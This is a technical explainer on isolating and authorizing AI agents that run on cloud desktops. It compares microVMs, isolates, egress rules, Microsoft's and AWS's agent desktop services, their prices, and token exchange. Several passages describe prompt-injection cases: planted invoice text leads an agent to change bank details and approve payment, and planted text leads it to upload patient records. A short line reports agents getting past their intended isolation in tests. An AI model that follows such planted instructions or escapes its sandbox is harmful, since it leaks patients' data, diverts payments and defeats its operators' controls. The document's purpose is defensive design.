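The 3 MB in the table is only the memory that Firecracker adds, so it does not show that a microVM uses far less memory than a container. The guest's kernel and programs also need memory, and the microVMs in the start-up tests had 256 MB each. In production, DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server, which fits the usual view that containers are lighter.

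The container figures come from Cloudflare, which uses them to promote isolates. Its own containers can be slower still. According to its documentation, they often take one to three seconds to start from cold, depending on factors such as the size of the software image.

AWS's tests suggest that the operating system accounts for more of a virtual machine's start-up time than the hypervisor. With the same minimal Linux kernel, QEMU started only about 50 milliseconds slower than Firecracker. Replacing that kernel with Ubuntu's standard one added 900 milliseconds. A Windows desktop would therefore still start slowly even on a minimal hypervisor.

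The pattern is similar for memory. QEMU's 131 MB would roughly double the needs of a Lambda function that uses 128 MB, but would add only about 3% to a desktop with 4 GB. Microsoft's cloud uses a different hypervisor, so these numbers are only a rough guide there. MicroVMs benefit a provider that runs thousands of tiny programs on each server much more than one that rents out whole desktops.

A provider can also hide slow starts by preparing machines in advance. The average number of spare machines it needs is the number of sessions that start each second multiplied by the seconds each machine takes to start. At eight sessions a second and 125 milliseconds per machine, it needs 8 × 0.125 = 1 spare. If each machine took 30 seconds, it would need 240 spares, all using memory while idle. The pharmacy, with one agent working through refills overnight, could wait the 30 seconds.

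### Cloudflare's runtime

A developer can use different boundaries for different parts of an agent's work. *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, by Carey and Carroll, introduces an early preview of a Cloudflare runtime (the software that executes an agent's commands) that offers both isolates and containers. Cloudflare argues that the world has nowhere near enough computing power to give every user's agent its own container. The company benefits from this argument because it sells the alternative, but the claim is plausible for agents that mostly read and edit files.

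The model chooses where each command runs, guided by the developer's short description of each environment. When fixing a bug, for example, the model can search the code for an error message in the isolate, where the runtime translates the command into JavaScript. To install packages and run the program's tests, it selects the container, which has a full Linux system. Both environments work on the same files, and the runtime copies changes made in the container back to the shared store.

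Cloudflare wants agents to need the container for less than 10% of their work. It reports that the leading models are very good at choosing when to use it, but gives no figures.

Each Cloudflare container runs inside its own virtual machine. A model that switches from an isolate to a container to get Linux tools therefore also gets a boundary that is probably harder to break. But the isolate and the container share files, so if a malicious package changes a script while running in the container, the changed script is still there when the agent next uses an isolate. The virtual machine gives good protection from that package to other customers, but not to the rest of the agent's own work.

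Microsoft plans to take risk into account more directly. According to InfoQ (2026), developers will write a policy that specifies what an agent may access, and Windows will enforce it by isolating the agent's process or giving it a separate session. Microsoft also plans to add microVMs for higher-risk work. If a policy is written in advance and the agent can't edit it, planted text can't lead the model to choose a weaker boundary.

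### Egress control

An agent can leak data without breaking out of its isolation. For example, it might work on a desktop on a server with no other customers, running on a hypervisor with no bugs, which the provider destroys after every session. If the agent opens a patient's record and follows a planted instruction to upload *patients.csv* to a website, it can do so through the browser because the desktop has ordinary internet access, and destroying the desktop afterwards doesn't retrieve the file.

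Microsoft says that if someone compromises an agent's Cloud PC, the impact "is contained to a disposable cloud instance". This is a fair description of damage to the machine's own files, but not of data the machine can send elsewhere. Prasakis treats the two problems as separate boundaries. One protects the host computer from the sandbox, while the other keeps data from leaving the sandbox and protects outsiders from attacks by the agent.

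Egress control is a set of rules on which outside addresses a machine may contact. The pharmacy could allow its prescription database and its wholesaler's ordering site, and block everything else. The upload would then fail, whatever the agent had read. These rules are also a form of permission, and they can be specific. A sample session on DeepSeek's platform allows downloads from PyPI, a public library of Python packages, but not from npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Small programs in the kernel check the address, port and protocol of each connection and reject any that aren't on the allowed list. The platform can change the list between stages of a task.

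A list of permitted addresses doesn't limit what the agent sends to them. If the wholesaler's site has a contact form, the agent can paste the patient list into it. A finer filter could inspect each web request and let the agent read pages but not submit forms, though the pharmacy's agent has to submit forms to order drugs. Varda and colleagues warn that such filters are hard to build because they must fully interpret every request to decide whether it is safe. They prefer to give the agent a few narrow functions and no general internet access. That suits an agent that writes code, but an agent working in a browser needs whatever connections the web pages make.

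Egress rules and sandboxes are software and can fail. Prasakis notes that agents in some tests in 2026 got past the isolation their developers had intended.

A developer can leave less to steal by keeping passwords and access keys outside the machine. In *Tracekit Box*, the microVM holds only a placeholder for each key. When the agent sends a request to an approved address, a program on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key and removes the key from any reply. An agent that published its placeholder on a public website would give away nothing useful. This doesn't protect the patient list, because the agent must be able to read it to do its job.

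## How two cloud desktop services run an agent's session

When a pharmacy rents agent desktops, the provider chooses the hypervisor and decides how to prepare, assign and clean the machines, leaving the pharmacy a limited set of options. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents and Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents could both run the pharmacy's refill. The agent's work would look much the same on either service, with larger differences after it disconnects.

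### The refill on Windows 365 for Agents

Microsoft's *Agent session lifecycle* divides a session into five phases: prepare, acquire, connect, act and release. Microsoft splits the work among four subsystems. Computer-Create provisions the machines, Computer-Get assigns them, and Computer-Do operates them. The fourth, Computer-See & Computer-Take Control, lets a person watch the screen or take control.

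The prepare phase comes before any agent needs a machine. The pharmacy's administrator defines a pool of interchangeable Cloud PCs by choosing a region, a machine size, the agents that may use the pool, and an image (a saved copy of a disk with Windows and other software already installed). Computer-Create then builds the machines by the same process used for employees' Cloud PCs and enrols each one in Intune and in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts and devices. Each machine runs the client program that will perform the agent's clicks.

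An agent checks a Cloud PC out of a shared pool for a task and returns it afterwards. If a pharmacy chain has 20 agents but never runs more than four at once, it needs only four Cloud PCs. Microsoft says that pooling makes on-demand machines for agents economically viable.

To get a machine for the refill, the pharmacy's application sends a check-out request that names the pool and the user whose account the session will use. The reply, which Microsoft says can take up to 30 seconds, contains a session identifier and two web addresses, one for the agent's tool calls and one for screen sharing. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the application can't tell whether it has a machine. If it attached its own identifier to the request, it can try again with the same identifier, and the second request will return the first session instead of reserving another Cloud PC.

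In the connect phase, the agent opens a channel to the machine and requests a list of tools. Entra issues tokens, which are data proving that an account has signed in. An attacker who copies an ordinary token can use it from another computer. Microsoft cryptographically binds its session tokens to the Cloud PC and says they can't be replayed from a different device. Such systems usually keep a secret key on the machine and require proof of that key whenever the token is presented, but Microsoft doesn't explain its method. The binding doesn't protect against an agent being misled by planted text, because that agent is already on the right machine.

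The agent then acts through Computer-Do, which relays each request to the client program inside the Cloud PC. No other session can use that Cloud PC in the meantime. Besides clicking and typing, some tools can run commands, manage windows, control a browser and use Windows' accessibility features, which give screen readers the names of buttons and fields. An agent could use these features to find "Submit" by its label instead of its position, if the old pharmacy program supplies a label.

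When the refill is finished, the application checks the machine in. Microsoft closes the channels, destroys the session's credentials and tokens, and returns the Cloud PC to its provisioned state before anyone can check it out again. It quarantines and replaces any machine that failed a health check. Microsoft replies to the check-in request before the clean-up happens, so the reply confirms only that it has accepted the request. If the application crashes before checking the machine in, Microsoft reclaims the machine after 30 minutes without activity, and a patient's record may stay open on the unattended desktop until then.

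### The refill on Amazon WorkSpaces

AWS runs its agent desktops on WorkSpaces Applications, a service that also streams desktop programs to people. An administrator installs the pharmacy program on a machine called an image builder and saves the result as an image. A fleet is a group of machines that start from this image. A stack is the set of rules for how agents connect to the fleet and what they can do there.

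AWS's *Get started providing agents with access to WorkSpaces Applications* describes three functions that the stack can switch on or off separately. Computer vision lets the agent take screenshots. Computer input lets it click, type and scroll. Screenshot storage saves the screenshots in the customer's own account with S3, AWS's file-storage service. The administrator must enable vision or input, and can't enable input without vision, so vision is always on and input is optional. If the pharmacy turns off screenshot storage, it keeps no screenshots for later review, but the model still receives every screenshot the agent takes.

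The agent connects to a managed MCP endpoint, a web address where AWS runs the MCP server, so the pharmacy doesn't have to install one. According to AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications MCP server*, the agent must sign every request with AWS credentials and must also prove that it may join a particular desktop session. On a fleet outside the company's directory, the proof is a streaming URL, a temporary link that the pharmacy generates for a named user. On a fleet inside the directory, it is a signed statement from the company's sign-in system.

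By default, the endpoint doesn't reply until the desktop is ready. If a developer requests an immediate reply instead, the agent at first has only one tool, which checks whether the desktop has started. The agent can do other work between checks.

Once connected, the agent has ten mouse tools, three keyboard tools and one screenshot tool. AWS uses the screenshot's 1280 by 720 pixel grid for click coordinates, so the orchestrator doesn't need the scaling arithmetic in Anthropic's sample code unless it shrinks the screenshot before passing it to the model. AWS's standard set has no tool for running commands, although an agent could open a command window with the mouse if the machine image allows it.

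Only one agent can connect to a session at a time, and a named user can have only one active session per fleet. To process five refills at once, the pharmacy needs five sessions under five user names. AWS charges a monthly fee for each of these agent users.

When the agent disconnects, the desktop session by default keeps running until it reaches the fleet's disconnect timeout. If the developer has turned on a separate option, the agent's request to close the connection also ends the session and terminates the machine running it. A developer who overlooks this option may leave the pharmacy program open after the agent disconnects, on a machine the pharmacy is still paying for.

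AWS says an agent can also connect directly to an image builder. This could save an administrator some installation work, but mistakes there last longer than on a fleet machine. If the agent installs a malicious package on the image builder and the administrator saves the result, every machine in the fleet will start with that package, even if each session gets a fresh machine.

### Direct calls instead of clicks

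The refill takes at least five exchanges between the model and the desktop when the agent uses the screen. MCP tool forwarding, AWS's way of letting agents directly call tools that run on the desktop, could reduce the central part of the refill to one call.

The administrator installs a small MCP server, a program that offers named tools, on the machine's image. A configuration file on the same image specifies how AWS should start it. If the forwarding switch is on, AWS connects to the server and adds its tools to the agent's list, alongside those for clicking and typing. For example, if the server offers a *create_refill* tool and the model calls it, the endpoint passes the call to the desktop, and the tool returns a confirmation number.

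The tool needs a way to reach the pharmacy program, such as through its database or a command the program accepts. Without one, the agent has to click through the form. Forwarding could still help with related tasks. One of AWS's examples is a tool server that works with files in a Documents folder.

AWS's accounts differ on what chooses between a direct call and a click. *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* describes the desktop service as routing each part of a task to the most efficient path, while *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents FAQs* assigns the routing to the customer's agent framework. The FAQ fits the technical documentation better, because forwarded tools appear in the agent's list and the agent chooses which ones to call. A model could probably ignore *create_refill* and fill in the form by clicking and typing.

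AWS cancels any forwarded call that takes longer than five seconds and returns an error. With an old program, this could lead to duplicate orders. If *create_refill* submits the order after three seconds but waits until the sixth for a confirmation number, the agent will get an error even though the order may exist, and if it tries again, the patient may get two refills. AWS advises developers to make forwarded tools return quickly. A safer version of *create_refill* would return a reference number immediately and let the agent check the order with a second tool.

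Forwarded tools have their own setting and run as the session's user, so an agent may still be able to make changes when computer input is turned off. For example, an agent with only vision and tool forwarding could place an order through *create_refill*. Microsoft's command and browser tools also save clicks, but they come with the service, whereas AWS forwards whatever tools the customer has installed.

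### The two products side by side

| | Windows 365 for Agents | Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Windows; Microsoft also lists Linux | Windows, in AWS's product description |
| Pooled or persistent | Shared pool; persistent machines in private preview only | Fleet of non-persistent machines |
| State kept after a session | None on the machine | Optional files and settings, in the customer's S3 storage |
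| What ends an abandoned session | 30 minutes without activity | The fleet's disconnect timeout |
| Public preview | 1 May 2026, US only | 5 May 2026 |
| General availability | Week of 1 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| US list price | $0.40 an hour | $0.10 an hour for a medium Windows machine, $0.05 an hour for the agent's connection and $6.42 a month per agent user |
| Optional or idle charges | $5 a month for each always-available machine | $0.025 an hour for each stopped on-demand machine |

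Linux support is unclear for both services. Microsoft tells software companies that its service supports both Windows and Linux, but its architecture document lists only Windows virtual machines. Microsoft does use Linux Cloud PCs for Researcher, an agent in its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that works through websites. AWS also rents Linux machines through WorkSpaces Applications, but it describes the agent product as access to a Windows desktop. The old pharmacy program runs on Windows, so either service could run it.

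The products also differ in how many sessions can share a machine. Microsoft reserves each Cloud PC for one session at a time. AWS's *Amazon WorkSpaces applications pricing* lists some fleets that run several users' sessions on one Windows machine, and the fee for agent users applies to these fleets too. Agents on the same machine share a Windows kernel, so they are separated more like two user accounts than like two virtual machines. A pharmacy that wants a separate virtual machine for each agent would need a single-session fleet.

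### What a month costs

Microsoft charges $0.40 per hour of use in the United States, $0.52 in most of Europe and $0.80 in South America. For another $5 a month in the United States, a customer can keep a Cloud PC ready for immediate use. At Ignite in November, Microsoft made the service eligible for Copilot Credits, its common currency for usage-based AI services, but did not announce a new hourly price.

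Suppose the pharmacy's agent works for two hours every night, or 60 hours in a 30-day month, which is enough for 1,800 refills at two minutes each. Microsoft would charge 60 × $0.40 = $24.00. AWS would charge a total of $14.92, made up of $6.00 for the machine, $2.50 for the connection after ten free hours, and $6.42 for the agent user.

The AWS total applies only if the pharmacy shuts down its fleet between shifts. If it leaves one on-demand machine provisioned all month, AWS charges the stopped rate for the other 660 hours. This adds $16.50 and brings the total to $31.42, more than Microsoft's price.

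AWS gives the example of an agent that works around the clock for 30 days, processing a bank document every five minutes. This costs $113.92, or about 1.3 cents per document. The same 720 hours on Microsoft's service would cost $288.

Microsoft is cheaper for occasional work because it charges no monthly fee for the agent's user. If *h* is the number of hours worked in a month, and *h* is more than ten, the two prices are equal when

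0.40*h* = 6.42 + 0.10*h* + 0.05(*h* − 10)

This gives about 24 hours, or about 87 hours with the stopped machine included. The machines compared may not be equally powerful, because Microsoft doesn't state in its price list what size of Cloud PC the $0.40 buys. The comparisons also leave out taxes, other licences and AWS's small charge for public internet addresses.

When an agent works can affect the bill more than the choice of provider. Microsoft says it totals the time agents spend on tasks within each hourly window and rounds up to the next full hour. For a smaller pharmacy that refills eight prescriptions a day, Microsoft would bill eight hours a day, or $96 a month, if the agent handled one refill in each of eight opening hours. If the agent processed all eight in a single evening window, the work would take 16 minutes and Microsoft would bill one hour a day, or $12 a month. AWS bills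 the agent's connection by the second, but it also charges for Windows on-demand machines by the hour.

Neither price includes use of the model. An average OSWorld 2.0 task cost $72 with Claude Opus 4.8, which would pay for 180 hours on one of Microsoft's machines.

### Work that takes several days

Microsoft describes its Cloud PCs for agents as "stateless", meaning that a machine keeps nothing from one session to the next. This works well for a two-minute prescription refill, but it is harder when the refill needs an insurer's approval. The agent fills in a request on Monday, attaches the doctor's letter and waits until Thursday for an answer. It then has to find the request again and still be signed in to the insurer's website to complete the refill.

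One way to manage this is to keep the session open. Microsoft sets no maximum duration, so the agent can hold the same Cloud PC for days if it sends at least one request every 30 minutes. Microsoft suggests requesting the screen size, which changes nothing on the desktop. Over three days the agent would need to send at least 144 requests, and no other agent could use the machine. Documents and log-ins would stay on the machine, so it would not be "stateless" during the session.

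Keeping three days of work in an open session is risky. If a failure in Microsoft's service or the agent's connection ends the session, the Cloud PC resets and any unsaved work is lost. The agent's tokens also expire independently of the session, and the application has to renew them. The insurer's website may sign the agent out before the tokens expire.

The cost of the wait is also unclear. Microsoft bills for time spent running tasks, and it defines a task as a sequence of operations that fulfils an instruction. A request for the screen size every half hour may or may not count as a task. If Microsoft bills all 72 hours, the wait would cost $28.80.

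The alternative is to check in the machine on Monday and check out a different one on Thursday. Microsoft recommends regularly saving progress to external storage so that the application can resume from its last checkpoint on a fresh Cloud PC. For the insurance request, the checkpoint would need to include the doctor's letter, the request number and a note of the last completed step. Two short sessions would cost $0.80.

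Files are easy to save this way, but log-ins are not, because the reset destroys the session's credentials. The agent can sign in again automatically to programs that accept the company's single sign-on, which uses one company account for many applications. If the insurer's website sends a code to an employee's phone whenever someone signs in from a new computer, somebody will have to enter the code on Thursday.

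The fleet machines in AWS's WorkSpaces Applications are non-persistent, and AWS directs customers who want non-persistent desktops to this service. But an administrator can turn on two options that save some things between sessions. Home folders keep the agent's files in S3, so the doctor's letter would still be there on Thursday. The other option saves application customizations and Windows settings. AWS's set-up guide doesn't specify whether those settings include website log-ins, so the pharmacy would have to test that with the insurer's site.

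These options make each session less independent of the last. If the agent saves a malicious file in its home folder, the file will still be there in the next session. Checkpoints on Microsoft's service create a similar risk, because the application may give a new agent session notes that include planted text from the old one.

The obvious solution is a Cloud PC that belongs to one agent and keeps its files, programs and log-ins, as an employee's does. Microsoft announced on 17 November 2026 that the service "will support persistent Cloud PCs" in a private preview, and asked interested customers to fill in a form or join Frontier, its early-access programme. It gave no price and no date for general availability. Agents had been able to use pooled Cloud PCs since at least May, when the US public preview opened. Press coverage of Ignite gave the impression that persistent ones were already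 available too. TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* said companies could now give agents their own Windows Cloud PC, just like a human worker.

So an ordinary customer could not yet give an agent a dedicated, persistent machine through this service. The $5 always-available option provides a Cloud PC that is ready to start immediately, but Microsoft's rule that every machine resets after a session has no exception for this option.

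### Missing details

Before putting patients' records on either service, the pharmacy would still want to know whether an agent's desktop can reach the whole internet. Microsoft's architecture, session and security documents don't state whether a new Cloud PC can do so by default. AWS says that agents inherit the same network isolation as human users, so their internet access depends on how the customer has set up the fleet. One AWS price example includes a public internet address for each machine, which suggests that direct internet access is at least common.

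Microsoft also promises that an agent can run only "allowlisted commands", but it does not list them in its account of the session. An allowlist that includes PowerShell, the Windows tool for running administrative scripts, would restrict an agent very little.

The reset is the most important of these gaps because the pool depends on it. Microsoft says that the machine returns to its provisioned state, but not how. It might delete the machine and build another from the image, or it might clean the existing one, which leaves more room for error. DeepSeek's "best-effort" clean-up of reused containers shows that a provider may accept that risk for speed.

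Neither company cites an independent test of its reset, and Microsoft cites no such test of its device-bound tokens. A customer such as the pharmacy could run a crude test of Microsoft's reset, because each Cloud PC has a computer ID that appears in the address the agent uses. The pharmacy could leave a marker file and a changed setting on one machine, check it in, and keep checking out machines until the same ID came back. If either change was still there, the reset would have failed, but if both were gone, the pharmacy would know only that Microsoft had removed those two changes. The test wouldn't work if Microsoft gives each rebuilt machine a new ID.

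## Whose identity the agent acts under

Resetting a desktop removes whatever the agent left on it, but it doesn't cancel an order the agent placed or a payment it approved. Whether the agent could do those things depended on the account it was using. An accounting program checks the account's permissions, whether a person or a model is moving the pointer. The pharmacy therefore has to decide whose account each agent will use, and that decision also determines whose name appears in the records if something goes wrong.

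The agent can borrow an employee's login or use its own account, called an agent identity. It can also use on-behalf-of access, which gives it a particular employee's permissions while the sign-in data identify both the employee and the agent.

Letting an agent use a person's login takes the least work. A coding agent on an engineer's laptop typically uses the engineer's stored credentials. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) explains that if a storage folder then disappears from the company's AWS account, AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, doesn't by itself show whether the engineer or the agent deleted it.

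Steele wants the log entry to identify the agent as well. Coding agents already pass identifying details to the tools they start. Claude Code, for example, passes a session number. The company's sign-in service could add these details to the engineer's token, and a recent AWS feature would copy them into CloudTrail. Steele says agents are easy to detect because they generally don't try to hide, but that proving to a remote sign-in service that an agent is present is a separate problem. An agent misled by planted text might delete the identifying details before acting. Even if the details are reliable, they only help the company work out afterwards who did what, because the agent can still do everything the engineer can.

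Giving the agent its own account solves the record-keeping problem more directly. Amazon does this internally, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, and its logs list each action under the identifier of the agent instead of the employee who started it. Techstrong.it reports that AWS spokespeople also recommended distinct identities to customers when the agent desktops entered preview. But somebody has to decide what the account may do, and an agent that works for several people needs the permissions for all of their tasks.

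### A clerk's invoice

Suppose an accounts clerk at the pharmacy chain asks an agent to enter a wholesaler's invoice. Three sets of permissions matter:

- The clerk's permissions, *C* = {read invoices, enter invoices, read supplier records, change suppliers' bank details, approve payments under $1,000, send e-mail as herself}
- The agent account's permissions, *A* = {read invoices, enter invoices, read supplier records, change suppliers' bank details, read payroll}
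- What the task needs, *T* = {read invoices, enter invoices, read supplier records}

The agent account has more permissions than the invoice requires because other employees use the same agent. It updates supplier records for the purchasing department and prepares a payroll summary for the finance director. The surplus authority is everything the agent can do that isn't in *T*:

| Arrangement | Permissions in force | Surplus authority | Identity in the audit log |
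|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | *C* | Change bank details, approve payments, send e-mail | Clerk |
| Agent's own account | *A* | Change bank details, read payroll | Agent |
| On behalf of the clerk, with all her permissions | *C* | Change bank details, approve payments, send e-mail | Clerk and agent |
| On behalf of the clerk, limited to permissions that both hold | *C* ∩ *A* | Change bank details | Clerk and agent |
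| On behalf of the clerk, limited to the task | *T* | None | Clerk and agent |

The borrowed login's extra permissions become dangerous if the invoice contains planted text saying that the wholesaler has a new bank account and wants immediate payment. An agent misled by that text can use the login to change the bank details and approve the payment itself, provided it is under $1,000. With its own account, the agent can change the details but can't approve anything, so the theft succeeds only if the person who approves the payment overlooks the new account number.

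On-behalf-of access with all of the clerk's permissions is as dangerous as the borrowed login. It puts the agent's name in the log, which helps investigators after a theft but doesn't prevent one. To prevent the theft, the company also has to narrow the agent's permissions. Limiting the agent to the permissions it shares with the clerk isn't enough, because those still include the bank details.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most that employee's permissions, and that many jobs need fewer (Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026)). By that rule, the agent's own account in this example is too broad, because it includes payroll and the clerk's doesn't. The clerk's full set of permissions meets the rule but includes three that the job doesn't need. HYPR, an identity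 company, sells a gateway that applies a stricter rule. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports that each agent starts with no permissions and can gain only tools that its human supervisor's role allows.

Recording both the agent's identity and the person's is more useful where a company requires two people for one transaction. Many companies have one employee enter a payment and another approve it. An agent that works on behalf of both employees could do both steps, and the accounting program would record two different people. Only a log that includes the agent would show that the same agent, perhaps misled by the same invoice, entered and approved the payment.

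### Exchanging one token for another

The usual way to get two identities into one sign-in is token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The tokens are typically signed sets of fields. These include the account the token represents (the subject), the service that should accept it (the audience), the actions it permits (the scope) and an expiry time. If the accounting system accepted such tokens, the clerk's request could work like this:

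1. The clerk signs in to the chat application where she gives the agent instructions. The company's authorization server, which issues tokens, returns one with the clerk as its subject and the agent's application as its audience.
2. The chat application sends the agent this token along with her request.
3. The agent sends the token to the authorization server as the "subject token". It can add a token of its own, the "actor token". It requests a new token for the accounting system, with a scope that covers only reading and entering invoices and reading supplier records.
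4. The server verifies the tokens and checks whether company policy lets this agent act for this clerk. The clerk's token can include a field that lists who may act for her.
5. The server issues a new token. Its subject is still the clerk, but its audience is the accounting system, its scope is narrower, and an extra field identifies the agent as the actor.
6. The agent presents the new token to the accounting system, which checks the signature, audience and expiry time. It then applies the clerk's permissions within the token's scope and can log both identities.

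The standard doesn't guarantee the narrow scope or the second identity. The authorization server sets the token's scope and may issue a token that identifies only the clerk. RFC 8693 calls this impersonation, because the accounting system can't distinguish the agent from the clerk. It uses the term delegation when the token also identifies the agent.

A product that offers token exchange may issue a token that identifies both the user and the agent, or one that leaves the agent out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) describes a token with both identities. But AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* sets the actor token to "None" when it shows how to connect an agent to Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. AWS verifies the agent before the exchange, and Salesforce can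 recognise the application that makes the request, but the agent supplies no identity token of its own. Salesforce's records may therefore show the employee and the application but not which agent acted. A company that needs both identities in its logs should inspect the tokens its services receive.

When one agent passes work to another, another token exchange can put the new agent in the token's actor field and nest the previous agent inside it. Under RFC 8693, a service bases access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only.

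An old desktop program probably can't read these tokens. On a cloud desktop, the sign-in has to lead to a Windows session under some account, and a program that relies on Windows accounts will apply that account's permissions. Microsoft and AWS differ on which account to use.

### Microsoft's agent accounts and AWS's on-behalf-of sign-in

Microsoft gives each agent its own account in the Entra directory, and administrators explicitly assign its access. Microsoft says that agents "never reuse or impersonate user credentials", and that only authorised agent accounts can start sessions on these Cloud PCs. Because the account is tied to the session instead of the machine, agents can share a pool of machines without sharing an account. A company can also apply its employee sign-in rules to agents, such as refusing access from a device that breaks company policy.

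With this design, the agent's sign-in doesn't show which employee asked for the work. Microsoft says administrators can find out by matching Agent 365's record of the employee's prompt with the sign-in and security logs. This works only if the records agree and the request went through a system that recorded it. An agent that starts the nightly refills on a timer has no prompt to trace, so the company would need to know who is responsible for the agent. Observer notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name such people.

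In AWS's May preview, agents authenticated through Identity and Access Management (IAM), AWS's system of accounts and permissions. From June, they could also work under employees' identities in a company's existing directory. AWS says agents using these identities were subject to the same access policies and audit attribution as employees.

One session could involve two identities. The agent signs its requests to AWS with IAM credentials, while the Windows desktop opens under a separate directory user. If the company created that user for the agent, the programs on the desktop would apply the agent's own permissions. If it chose an employee's account, the agent would in effect be using the employee's login on the desktop, although AWS could still identify the IAM credentials used to send the clicks.

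The on-behalf-of sign-in that AWS added in November is a managed way to use the employee's account. Kerravala notes that the agent takes on her identity, her permissions and her Group Policies, the settings administrators apply to Windows users and computers. AWS authenticates the employee and the agent separately and records both, according to the Korean news article *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026). AWS also issues temporary credentials for each session, so the agent doesn't have to keep a long-lived password.

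Under the on-behalf-of option, an agent handling the clerk's invoice therefore starts with all her permissions. 최 reports that companies can set which desktops and permissions each agent has, which could remove some of the permissions it doesn't need. However, they can't easily let the agent enter invoices but stop it from changing bank details if both are screens in the same old program and the program checks only the Windows account. The program's log would probably show only the clerk, so an investigator would have to match its times against AWS's record to find the agent.

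At its annual conference, re:Invent, AWS also promoted the opposite approach with IAM for Agents, which gives an agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity instead of, for example, an employee's permissions, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview of what is probably the same feature. The previewed feature addresses cases where several agents share one IAM role, a set of permissions that different programs can take on. AWS assigns each agent an identity based on evidence from the service that runs it, so the agent can't just claim a name. Administrators can use these identities in access policies and trace actions to individual agents in CloudTrail.

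The preview covers only AgentCore and an AWS service for running containers, so a pharmacy whose orchestrator runs on its own server would not get a verified identity this way. The verification also does not show that an agent is behaving properly. If planted text misleads the agent into changing a supplier's bank details, the request will still have a valid identity.

AWS's two approaches suit different jobs. On-behalf-of access makes sense when an employee requests something and the answer should depend on what she is allowed to see. It also ties the agent's access to her employment, because disabling her account when she leaves should stop the agent from signing in as her. The nightly refills belong to no particular employee and shouldn't stop because one pharmacist resigns. For these, it makes sense to give the agent its own account, although somebody has to remember to close it when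 the agent is no longer in use.

An agent can also act on behalf of a person who isn't present. On 29 November, AWS previewed its IAM Credential Broker, which obtains access to outside services for agents. ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に AWSが外部認証を統合する新機能「AWS IAM Credential Broker」が登場* explains that a user approves access once and the broker then renews the tokens in the background. An agent acting for that user gets only that user's permissions. This is convenient for long tasks, but an employee could easily forget that an agent she approved in January can still act for her in June.

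### The confused deputy

In the invoice example, the agent's own account can read payroll data but the clerk's can't. If the clerk asks the agent what her manager earns and it tells her, she has got around her own permissions without breaking into anything, because the request came from an account authorized to read the data.

Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, named this problem the "confused deputy" in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form. It had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, but the folder also held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. The compiler had both its own authority and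 the user's, with no way to specify which one applied to each file.

AWS gives a modern version in which employees in Sales and Finance use the same chat agent. Sales needs contracts, pricing strategies and details of prospective deals, while Finance needs invoices, payment records and financial reports. A developer might give the agent access to everything and have its code filter each query by the user's department. If a bug or a planted instruction removes the filter, a Sales employee can read Finance's data.

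AWS's solution gives the agent no database access of its own and passes on the employee's authorization instead. When a Sales employee signs in, the sign-in service puts her department in a signed token. The agent sends this token to AWS's credential service, which verifies it. In the sample code, the service then returns credentials that last 15 minutes and carry a Sales label. The database's access policy allows these credentials to read only records filed under Sales. If the agent requests a Finance invoice, AWS refuses before the database returns anything. The agent can't change the label, because the credential service takes it from the signed token.

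AWS claims that "no amount of prompt manipulation can bypass those boundaries". It reports no attack tests, but the design supports the claim for the database if the policy is correct. The same post describes a weaker arrangement for searching documents, where the agent's own code still adds the department filter because AWS's permission system can't check it. AWS recommends separate document collections for companies that need stricter isolation.

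HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a repost of an AWS guide, warns that sending the employee's original token to every service makes every tool that receives it a confused deputy. A tool that needs the token only to look up a contract could also present it to any other service that accepts it. Exchanging the original token for one with a single audience prevents this.

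Passing on the user's authorization limits only what the agent can fetch. If the agent stores a Finance employee's conversation in memory and later uses it to answer someone in Sales, it doesn't need to query the database, so the database's access policy doesn't apply.

On a cloud desktop, whether the remedy works depends on the program. With AWS's on-behalf-of sign-in, the desktop opens as the employee who made the request, and a program that uses Windows accounts will apply her permissions. But if the whole office shares one password for the old program, her identity makes no difference once it is open. With Microsoft's agent accounts, the company could create one agent for Sales and another for Finance and restrict who can instruct each. That is manageable for two departments, but for 200 employees with individual permissions it would mean recreating much of the staff directory.

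The remedy does not protect against the planted text in the wholesaler's invoice, even though that attack also creates a confused deputy. Whoever wrote the text has no right to change the bank details, but the agent that reads it works with the clerk's authority. The accounting system accepts the change because the clerk is allowed to make it. Giving the agent fewer permissions or having a person check the change helps against this attack.

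### A password typed during takeover

Both designs assume that the company's sign-in system controls whose authority the agent has. An employee can break this assumption by typing her own password into the agent's session. For example, if the refill agent reaches an insurer's website that accepts only an employee's login, she may take over the pointer and keyboard, sign in as herself and return control to the agent.

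The insurer's website gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that shows the employee has signed in. It then treats any request with that cookie as hers, even after the agent resumes clicking. In the same session on a Microsoft Cloud PC, the agent's permissions still apply to Windows and the company's files, but the employee's apply on the insurer's website. The agent can use her login there without having typed her password. Microsoft's rule that only agent accounts can start a session doesn't prevent this, because the agent had already started it.

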